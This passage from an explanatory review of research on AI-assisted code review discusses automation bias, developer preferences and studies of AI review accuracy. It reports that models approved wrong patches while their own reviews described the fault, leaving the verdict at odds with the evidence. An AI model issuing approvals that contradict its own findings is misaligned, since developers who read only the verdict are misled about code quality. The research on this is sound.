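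The redirected attention suggests some deference, since a person who follows the AI's comments may look less closely at the rest of the code. Few studies test deference more directly. The 34-person experiment on trust in AI review can't show whether people follow bad advice, because the AI's recommendation was always right. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* still lists automation bias, the tendency to defer to automated advice, as a subject for controlled studies.

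People may like AI reviews whether or not the reviews catch more bugs. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at WirelessCar, a Swedish company, generally preferred to get an AI review at the start rather than ask the AI questions as they went. Their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Yang and colleagues cite a study of 4,335 pull requests at a company that introduced AI review. Developers acted on many of the AI's comments, but some were wrong or irrelevant, and pull requests took longer to close on average.

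How much an AI review helps a person may depend on which part of it they read. The models tested by Shen and colleagues accepted wrong patches in 290 reviews, but 111 of those reviews described the fault that made the patch wrong. The models may have noticed the fault and decided that the problem report didn't require fixing it. Someone who knew what the requester wanted could have overruled them, but only if they read more than the verdict.

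Rejections gave people more evidence they could check. Of the 232 reviews that rejected a patch, 216 included either an input with its output or a command the model had run and its result. A developer can repeat that check and compare the result with the requirement, without deciding whether the AI's argument is convincing.
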